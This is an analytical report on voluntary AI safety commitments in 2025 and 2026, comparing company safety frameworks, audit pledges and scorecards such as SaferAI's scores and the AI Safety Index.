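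The six promised to set up internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. Each will also have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and a committee of its board will review the auditor's reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. The signed text left open the possibility that the steps could later become law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

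The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on deadlines with a White House task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

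The companies at the White House went further than the Seoul signatories in one respect, because each agreed to let an outsider examine its controls. The Seoul signatories promised a document and only had to explain what part outsiders played, if any. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no such inspection in the years that King and Lenox studied.

The audits could still be superficial. Each company hires its own auditor, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dated steps don't include publishing the findings either. If the pattern after Seoul holds, most or all of the six companies will have an auditor under contract by early January, since anyone can check that. It will be much harder to learn how much the auditor may see and what happens if it finds a problem.

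The second pledge was the Paris Call of 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Five of the companies had also signed at Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The other four were Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia. Stanciuc adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. Google and Meta did not sign.

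Developers that signed in Paris promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to have mechanisms for shutting down any model operations within their control, including during training. The limit to operations within their control matters for a company such as Mistral, which lets people download many of its models and can't switch off a copy running on someone else's computers.

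The signatories also agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. In a country with no such standards, that promise requires nothing yet. The declaration sets no deadlines and doesn't assign anyone to report which companies have complied. It also doesn't require each company to publish a safety framework, which was the one Seoul promise that proved easy to check. Instead, governments and companies would work together on a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks.

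The third set, the Dumfries House Principles, hardly counts as a pledge. King Charles brought AI executives together in Scotland in September, and after further talks the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published ten principles on 4 December. They call for prudence at the frontier, human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, according to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026). People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, but the foundation did not intend the principles as a system of regulation. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement. Because no company signed them, later conduct can't be used to judge whether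 anyone kept to them.

Nine of the 20 Seoul signatories signed a new pledge in Washington or Paris, and only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in both places. The nine included eight of the 12 companies that had published a framework and one of the eight that had published nothing or only a partial substitute. In the chemical industry, by contrast, the dirtier companies were more likely to join the voluntary code. The new signatures are poor evidence of willingness, however, because the White House accord was for large American companies, so most of the companies that had missed the Seoul deadline had no chance to sign it.

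Of the companies without a framework at the end of 2025, only Mistral signed a new pledge. By The Midas Project's stricter test, at least three companies fell short and signed again, because Meta and xAI also failed it in February 2025 and then signed at the White House. As far as the published terms show, neither new pledge required signatories to have kept their earlier commitments. The Paris declaration lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for it, but does not mention that some of the companies that made them, including one of its signatories, had not published the frameworks they promised.

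## What the later frameworks copied and what they left out

The second-tier developers that published safety frameworks followed the leaders' outline fairly closely. By December 2025, all nine had described safeguards, some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the policy, but only five had said when they would stop developing a model, and only four had planned tests meant to draw out everything a model can do. Both leading and second-tier developers have also weakened some of their firmest promises.

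### Element by element

In August 2024 METR listed the elements that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, and it later checked the other nine frameworks against that list. These three companies have every element by definition, and the list omits any good idea that only a later company had. The list is therefore a poor measure of quality, but it is useful for measuring copying. The table gives METR's December 2025 results for the nine later frameworks.

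| Element | Later frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 9 of 9 | – |
| Some form of oversight | 9 of 9 | – |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 9 of 9 | – |
| Protection of model weights | 8 of 9 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 6 of 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Schedule for evaluations | 6 of 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for withholding a release | 6 of 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
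| Conditions for halting development | 5 of 9 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 4 of 9 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

A company can satisfy any of the top three rows with a few sentences. Protecting model weights costs much more, but developers have commercial reasons to do it anyway. The elements that spread least could require a company to run harder tests or hold back a model. This pattern fits a prediction from other industries, that late adopters copy the visible form of a practice more faithfully than its costly parts.

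Leaving out elicitation is a serious omission because a model that refuses a dangerous question once may still answer it if someone rephrases it, gives the model software tools or trains it further. If testers don't try these methods, a low score is weak evidence of what the model can do. Magic and xAI set thresholds without describing full elicitation, so either company could follow its framework and still miss a dangerous capability.

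Coverage varies widely between companies. Meta, Microsoft and G42 included all nine elements and Amazon eight, while Naver and Nvidia included five and Cohere four. These totals depend partly on judgement. In its March 2025 comparison, METR did not credit Cohere with deployment safeguards, or Nvidia with oversight or a condition for halting development. By December it credited each company with the elements it had been missing, although neither had revised its framework.

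A coarser comparison would hide most of these differences. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides a framework into three core areas: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance. All twelve published frameworks contain something on each, so by that measure the leaders' practice spread completely.

The later companies also mostly covered the same dangers as the leaders. Eight of the nine cover biological or chemical weapons and seven cover cyberattacks. But only Magic, Microsoft and Amazon joined the three leaders in covering AI that automates AI research. That risk matters most to a company whose models are good enough to speed up its own research, so a developer well behind the frontier has some reason to leave it out.

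### Borrowed wording

Shared topics are weak evidence of copying, but some of the frameworks also share wording.

Microsoft seems to have drawn on the frameworks of two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's first framework graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft uses the same four labels. The version of Anthropic's policy that was current when Microsoft published set a weapons threshold at significant help for people with "basic STEM backgrounds". Microsoft's high level includes meaningful help for a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a "STEM education".

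Three frameworks use similar wording about staff complaints. Anthropic lets employees "anonymously notify" a senior officer of possible noncompliance with its policy. G42 lets them "anonymously report potential concerns of non-compliance", and xAI's first draft let them "anonymously report concerns about noncompliance". The similarity could come from ordinary corporate practice, since many large companies have confidential complaint channels, but the promise is also easy to copy.

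The closest match is between Google DeepMind's and xAI's definitions of the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's refers to a model's help with the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a threat, and xAI (2026) used the same phrase in June 2026. xAI credits the European Union's code of practice for some of its terminology, so the two companies may have had a common source. METR had also reprinted Google DeepMind's sentence six months earlier, so xAI's drafters could have copied the phrase from there.

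Companies rarely say whom they copied. One exception is xAI (2025), which wrote in its August 2025 framework that its method for measuring sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, came from Anthropic.

### SaferAI's scores

Counting a framework's elements gives a vague promise the same credit as a firm one. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, tried to measure the difference in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

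The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them (including setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards and security, and governance. A framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary provision on each criterion. It scored higher for saying the company "will" do something than for saying it "may consider" it. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

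| Developer | Forum member | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | No | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
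| Amazon | Yes | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | No | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | No | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | No | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | No | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Best provisions combined (peer ceiling) | – | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |
| Median of the twelve | – | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

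The criteria describe an ideal that other industries took decades to approach, so the low scores are less informative than the differences between companies. The scores are also based only on the text of the frameworks. A careful company with a short document would score lower than a company that ignored its own detailed document.

Several elements that METR counted as present had little substance. METR found an evaluation schedule in nine of the twelve frameworks, but seven of the twelve scored 10% or less for committing to regular tests, so at least four of the nine schedules were little more than a mention. Naver was an exception among the later adopters. It scored 90%, well above most larger companies, for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

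METR credited xAI with protecting its model weights, but SaferAI gave xAI 0% on security because it had promised only "appropriate information security standards" without specifying them. Amazon described encryption and other measures in nearly three pages of detail and scored 74%, the highest of the twelve, compared with 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon runs a large cloud-computing business and probably wrote down what it was already doing, so its high score is poor evidence that it learned from the leading developers.

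Safeguards on released models were less specific. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Cohere listed measures such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, but did not say which would apply at each capability level. A threshold is much less useful when outsiders can't tell what the company has to do if a model crosses it.

### Good provisions that few companies copied

If a company adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each of SaferAI's criteria, it would score 54%, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. That is three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. Every provision behind the 54% is already in a published framework, so the gap between a company's score and the ceiling roughly measures what it could have copied and didn't.

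The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for its framework, and only G42 had set up a formal management committee for AI risk. OpenAI and Naver gave their boards the clearest oversight role, and Nvidia planned regular safety drills. None of these measures requires a scientific breakthrough, and banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had similar arrangements.

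The ceiling for risk analysis, by contrast, is only 39%, partly because no company had stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, so late adopters had no such statement to copy. Stelling and colleagues therefore suggest that companies may be able to improve governance by adopting existing practices, while better risk analysis may first require new methods.

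The ceiling probably overstates how much a company could copy. It takes the highest of twelve scores on every criterion, and some of those scores are high because the scorers were generous. Some of the best provisions may also not suit every company, since a small start-up has little use for several layers of committees.

Good provisions have spread no better from smaller developers to the leaders than from the leaders to smaller developers. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the five that SaferAI regarded as having the most capable models. Google DeepMind, one of the first companies to publish a framework, scored lower on governance than Naver. Stelling and colleagues also consider a less flattering explanation for the smaller companies' high marks, which is that a developer with weaker models can promise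 a lot because it doesn't expect to have to act on those promises soon.

### Forum members and non-members

The six Frontier Model Forum members average 24.0% in SaferAI's scores, compared with 14.2% for the six other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not need the Forum's advice to write their frameworks, account for a large part of this gap. The other four members average about 19%, and G42, which is not a member, scores higher than each of them.

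Forum members have no advantage over non-members in governance once Anthropic and OpenAI are left out. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft average 18.3%, and the non-members average 18.7%. Discussions at the Forum have not led these four companies to write Anthropic's or OpenAI's governance arrangements into their own frameworks.

Those four members lead clearly in analysing risks, averaging 19.3% against 12.7%, and by more in treating them, at 24.5% against 11.8%. Size may explain part of the lead in treating risks, because the criteria include security and safeguards, on which large technology companies already employ many people. It can't explain all of it, because Nvidia is also very large and scored 14%. The lead could also be a selection effect, if the Forum mostly admitted companies that already had bigger security teams.

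### Advisers and templates

G42's framework is the best-documented case of a practice reaching a second-tier developer, and the practice arrived mainly through advisers. G42 says it worked with SaferAI and METR on the framework, and in a press release it credits both with helping to shape its governance and its plans for reducing risk.

SaferAI had a conflict of interest, which it disclosed, because it helped write G42's framework and later ranked it third of twelve using a standard it had also developed. The framework may have scored well because SaferAI's advice improved it, or because its advisers and examiners had the same idea of what a framework should contain. METR's comparison doesn't settle which, since METR advised G42 too. Leaving G42 out would lower the non-members' average to 12.2%, so any favouritism would make the Forum members' lead look smaller than it is.

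Outside compliance reviews may show how advisers spread ideas. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) names Anthropic and G42 as companies that had promised to let an outsider check whether they follow their own frameworks. G42 promised annual external audits, while Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to whether it had followed its procedures. G42 could have taken the idea from Anthropic's policy or from its own advisers. People from both SaferAI and METR co-wrote the paper, which recommends such reviews.

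Other developers could work from published guidance. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, written for its AI safety summit in November 2023, set out nine processes for companies' safety policies before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had published a framework. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* described a consensus on the main components when only a handful of companies had written a framework. The summary by Buhl and colleagues appeared five days before the Paris deadline, probably too late to influence many first drafts.

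METR went further and wrote templates for companies to fill in. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes sample wording that anyone may reuse without asking permission. It draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice and partly on METR's own list of common elements, so a company that used it would be copying the leaders indirectly. But METR released this version in August 2025, too late to influence the first draft of any of the nine second-tier frameworks.

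The one clear sign that the Forum's work reached a company outside it comes from xAI. In December 2025, xAI wrote that it refers to "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum" and gave red-team testing as its example (xAI, 2025). It did not name a report or say what it had changed in response. By June 2026, xAI had dropped this reference but kept its references to two general standards for managing AI risk.

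### The thresholds xAI dropped

xAI's first draft contained an idea that many other frameworks lacked, which was to attach numbers to particular tests. In February 2025 xAI (2025) listed six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill in biology and hacking, each with a maximum score. It had not settled on the numbers. Each limit read "X%", followed by an example, and xAI said it would choose the real ones in a later version.

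xAI's draft gave 15% as an example limit for the Virology Capabilities Test. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best language model of January 2025 scored 35.4%. The example limit for a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology was 65%, although OpenAI's older GPT-4 had already scored 82.2%. Since existing models were well over these limits, xAI presumably meant to test a model with its safeguards on, so that refusing to answer would lower the score. Under the draft, safeguards were adequate only if the model stayed within the limits, with an exception where the benefits of a release outweighed the risks.

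In the finished version of its framework, published in August 2025, xAI kept most of the tests but set no limits for them. Instead, it set two conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure.

Both conditions concern how a model behaves when someone asks it a question and place no limit on what it is able to do. A model that knew enough to help build a weapon could pass by refusing 96 requests out of 100, and anyone who found a way around the refusals could still get that help. The second condition is also very lenient. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

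The rest of the text also became less firm. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat, but in the final version it "may notify" them. The final version also dropped a promise to have qualified outsiders attack xAI's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had already exceeded the draft's example limits for hacking before the final version removed them.

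That timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI dropped the limits because its model had crossed them. The numbers were only examples, and xAI may have learned that the test was a poor guide to danger. It did not explain the change, so outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason or whether it wanted more freedom.

The final version committed xAI to less than the draft did, but it described the danger of biological and chemical weapons better. xAI worked with outside specialists to identify the steps at which someone making such a weapon would most need help, and it set up filters to block conversations about those steps. SaferAI considered xAI's analysis the best published account of how such an attack might unfold.

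xAI kept its two numerical conditions in December 2025, in a version written to comply with a new California law. The version of June 2026 has no numerical thresholds at all.

### Weaker models and shorter frameworks

Cohere, which mainly sells AI to businesses, left out more than any other company. Its framework covers dangers such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. It excludes radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that act autonomously or copy themselves, because Cohere considered studies of whether these could lead to real harm "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Cohere was at least more open than most companies, which gave no reason for the dangers they left out.

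Cohere's reasoning is a fair argument against spending heavily on autonomy tests in early 2025, but a weaker one for having no threshold. The leading developers made conditional promises because the evidence was uncertain, and a promise to act if a model shows a certain ability requires little of a developer while no model has it. Cohere could have named evidence that would lead it to reconsider, such as a competitor's model copying itself in a test.

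A broader defence is that developers with less capable models have less to guard against. A start-up whose models are well behind those already on sale adds little to what a would-be attacker can do, and a large programme of tests would take up staff it may not have. METR partly accepts this. Its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers below the frontier, starts with cheap preliminary tests and leaves the more demanding measures for later. Homewood and colleagues likewise warn that outside compliance reviews may be too expensive for small companies, because some costs are the same whatever the size of the review.

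The defence works best for expensive tests and audits. It doesn't explain why a company would fail to say who decides on a release, when doing so takes only a few lines. Some of the lower scorers also can't use this defence. SaferAI counted xAI among the five developers with the most capable models, yet gave it 5% for treating risks, the lowest score of the twelve.

### The retreat from pause commitments

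In 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first framework, withdrew its best-known promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out which safeguards the company would need at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. The third version, announced on 24 February, no longer commits the company to pausing on its own (Anthropic, 2026). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers Anthropic's own plans, published risk reports and external reviews of them.

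Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was competition. In its new policy, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without action by regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

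This argument has some merit, since a pause by Anthropic would achieve little if a less careful company released an equally capable model a few months later. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and part of the value of its promise was that others might match it. By December 2025, eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting development, though SaferAI gave none of them more than 50% for a clear policy on when to halt.

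People who had relied on the promise were angrier. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. A second-tier developer that wants to avoid a pause commitment can now cite Anthropic's reasons. Unlike xAI, though, Anthropic did explain its change at length.

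Google DeepMind's framework also became less precise in 2025. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and it named the internal councils that would review decisions. Version 3.0 removed the figure and referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public text without changing what it does internally.

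Several companies have also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model no more dangerous than a competitor's might never reach it. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, allowed release decisions to consider such comparisons with other developers' models.

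Each clause is defensible by itself, because a safeguard achieves less when attackers can use someone else's model. The Forum has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But when several companies have such clauses, one could weaken its safeguards, a second could cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third could cite both. All three would have followed their frameworks, and the public would have less protection than any of them originally promised.

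It isn't clear that these clauses spread by imitation. Meta had one in February 2025, before Google DeepMind did, so a leader may have followed a second-tier developer, or each may have reacted separately to the same competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, still keeps the idea in some form, in an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

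Not every second-tier developer followed Anthropic's retreat. In June 2026 xAI wrote that it would develop or release a model only if it judged the risks acceptable, a firmer condition than any in its 2025 frameworks. But xAI decides what counts as acceptable, and without numerical thresholds, outsiders would find it hard to show that it had decided wrongly.

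## Scorecards comparing forum members with other developers

Frontier Model Forum members averaged 74% on a scorecard of how well companies kept the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023, compared with 41% for other companies. The gap is about half as large when the comparison is limited to more similar companies, and differences in size and earlier habits could explain much of the rest. On a separate scorecard, second-tier developers fell further behind the leaders between December 2025 and July 2026.

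These scorecards cover testing, disclosure and other conduct as well as the text of safety frameworks, which was all that SaferAI scored. They still rely mostly on what companies publish.

### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how far all 16 had kept their commitments.

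They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

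| Company | Forum member | White House commitments | Seoul signatory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | 80.0% |
| Google | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | 73.3% |
| Amazon | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% |
| Meta | Yes | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% |
| IBM | No | September 2023 | Yes | 53.3% |
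| Nvidia | No | September 2023 | Yes | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | No | September 2023 | No | 50.0% |
| Palantir | No | September 2023 | No | 46.7% |
| Cohere | No | September 2023 | Yes | 43.3% |
| Scale AI | No | September 2023 | No | 40.0% |
| Adobe | No | September 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Inflection AI | No | July 2023 | Yes | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | No | September 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Apple | No | July 2024 | No | 13.3% |

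The six Forum members took the top six places. Six companies picked at random from the 16 would do that about once in 8,000 tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Members met an average of 22.3 of the 30 indicators, and the other ten companies averaged 12.2.

The difference was especially large on the indicators closest to dangerous-capability evaluations. Five of the six members got credit for publishing safety evaluations, and none of the other ten companies did. Several companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Microsoft, had published some safety results but nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they got no credit. All six members got credit for internal red-teaming, but only Nvidia did among the others.

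Non-members did not publish testing for severe dangers, but they were not especially secretive in general. On public reporting as a whole, which also covers a model's abilities, limitations and proper uses, IBM and Nvidia each scored 86%, ahead of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft at 71%.

Members did not do well at everything either. Meta scored zero on protecting model weights, as did nine of the ten non-members. The tenth, Palantir, got full marks by default because the scorers did not consider it a frontier developer.

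### How much of the gap membership could explain

Some of the gap comes from the scoring rules. Every Forum member got two points for belonging to the Forum, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a body that shares information about risks. The ten non-members earned four points in total on the same two indicators. This difference accounts for 1.6 of the 10.1 indicators between the groups' averages, or about 5 of the 34 percentage points.

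It was reasonable to award those points, because the companies had promised to share information and the Forum exists partly for that purpose. But the points show only that a company belongs to the Forum, not that joining changed how it tests or releases models.

The non-members are also a mixed group. For example, Palantir mainly sells data-analysis software, and Adobe's models generate images. The four that also signed at Seoul (Cohere, IBM, Inflection and Nvidia) are closer to the Forum members in what they build. It also makes sense to leave out Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, since the question is whether the Forum helped the companies following them. The table makes these adjustments one at a time, using Wang and colleagues' published scores.

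| Comparison | Members' average | Non-members' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 companies, 30 indicators | 22.3 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Without the two information-sharing indicators | 20.3 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| And only the four non-members that signed at Seoul | 20.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| And only the three second-tier members | 18.7 | 13.5 | 5.2 |

About half of the original gap remains. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft still scored clearly higher than Cohere, IBM, Inflection and Nvidia, but with only seven companies, the exact size of the gap means little.

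The timing makes it unlikely that the Forum produced most of what remains. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, only seven months before the cut-off for evidence and ten months after they made the same promises to the White House. Two of Meta's points rest on material from 2022, before the Forum existed, about a climate research partnership and a free course on deep learning.

Membership also overlaps almost completely with early signing, since the companies that signed in July 2023 were the six current Forum members and Inflection. They averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better.

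Inflection is the only company that signed in July 2023 but never joined the Forum, so only its score can help separate the effect of early signing from that of membership. It scored 36.7%, below the September average. Not being a member could explain the low score, but so could size, because Inflection was a start-up with far less money than the other six early signers.

A selection effect from the Forum's entry requirements would produce a gap much like the one Wang and colleagues found. Companies that build frontier models have more reason to test for severe dangers, and most have large staffs who can document the results.

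It is still reasonable to think the Forum had some effect. Wang and colleagues note that it published technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Its meetings may also have helped newer members learn which tests to run. Amazon, for example, reported evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats with its Nova models in December 2024, after joining the Forum. But Amazon had already promised the White House it would report such evaluations, and the Forum's longer technical reports came out in 2025, too late to affect any of these scores.

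### Disclosure before and after Amazon and Meta joined

A better test would be to score Amazon and Meta before and after they joined the Forum. The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes close. Academic researchers score developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about training data, computing power, safety tests and the effects of a model's use. They published the second edition in May 2024, the month both companies joined, and the third in December 2025.

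Amazon and Meta both scored lower on transparency after joining the Forum, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Amazon's score fell by 2 points and Meta's by 29, roughly half its previous score. Scores also fell for the other three Forum members in the index, by 5 points for Anthropic, 6 for Google and 14 for OpenAI. The index did not score Microsoft.

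Non-members' results varied more. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, improved considerably. AI21 Labs fell by less than 10 points and Mistral by 37.

The average for all companies dropped from 58 to 41, partly because the researchers replaced some indicators and raised the standard for others. The new standards applied to every company, so they don't readily explain why Meta's score fell so much further than Amazon's. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes such changes in scores to real shifts in practice and notes that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

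Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66, which shows that a company can become much more open without belonging to the Forum.

The index's five Forum members average about 38 points and the eight other companies about 42, the reverse of the order that Wang and colleagues found. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for the reversal, since the other five non-members average only about 21. These three companies sell mainly to businesses, which may expect more documentation than ordinary users do. Wan and colleagues suggest that the Forum members, which all ranked in the middle, want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from an excellent one.

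General openness is a poor guide to whether a company has adopted frontier safety practices. IBM scored 95 points, the highest in the index's history, but had not published a safety framework. The index also gives a lot of weight to training data and computing power, which matter for copyright and the environment but show little about whether anyone tested a model for dangerous abilities.

### The gap in the AI Safety Index

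The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) focuses more on severe risks. It is the fourth edition, after those of November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. The first edition covered six companies. The latest covers nine and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside reviewers grade the companies from A+ (4.3) to F (0).

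Eight companies appear in both of the two most recent editions, and the table compares their July scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu AI, are Chinese developers.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
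| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Average of the three leaders | 2.35 | 2.32 | −0.04 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Average of the other five | 1.08 | 0.84 | −0.24 |
| Gap between the averages | 1.28 | 1.48 | +0.20 |

(Gaps and changes are worked out before rounding.)

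The gap between the leaders and the other five widened by about a sixth. The leaders' scores barely changed, so nearly all of the widening came from the other five's overall decline. Only Meta improved among the five, although in December the institute had seen promising signs that some of them might narrow the gap by the next edition.

Three of the five are Chinese companies, which work under different rules and have their own reasons for publishing less. Without them, the gap still widened, though only by 0.11.

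The two editions are not perfectly comparable, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and two reviewers left while a new one joined. But a harsher panel should have lowered the leaders' scores too, and their average fell by only 0.04. The scores are also more informative than the letter grades, since a fall of 0.03 was enough to move OpenAI from a C+ to a C.

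The leaders' averages held steady, but their testing declined. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ for risk assessment. Reviewers objected that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the July edition. Second-tier developers were therefore falling behind companies that had also gotten worse at one of the most demanding practices.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

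Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Their grades in each area show where they changed.

| Area | Meta, 2025 | Meta, 2026 | xAI, 2025 | xAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | D | D− |
| Current harms | D+ | D− | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C− | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
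| Information sharing | D− | D+ | C | D |

Meta improved mainly by publishing and testing more. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's new framework gave more detail on how the company identifies risks and how those risks could lead to harm. Meta had also run more internal and external evaluations and offered rewards to outsiders who found flaws related to catastrophic risks. Reviewers noticed a change in the company's attitude to advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle.

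Meta improved less than its jump in the rankings suggests. Its old score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth in July 2026, because the scores of the companies around it fell. Its grade for current harms got worse, and reviewers criticised its record on children's safety.

Meta is the only second-tier Forum member that the index grades, which makes it a useful test of membership's effect. In December 2025, 19 months after joining, it ranked below xAI and Z.ai, neither of which is a member. It improved only as legal deadlines approached and its leadership changed. Those are more likely causes than membership, which had made little visible difference until then.

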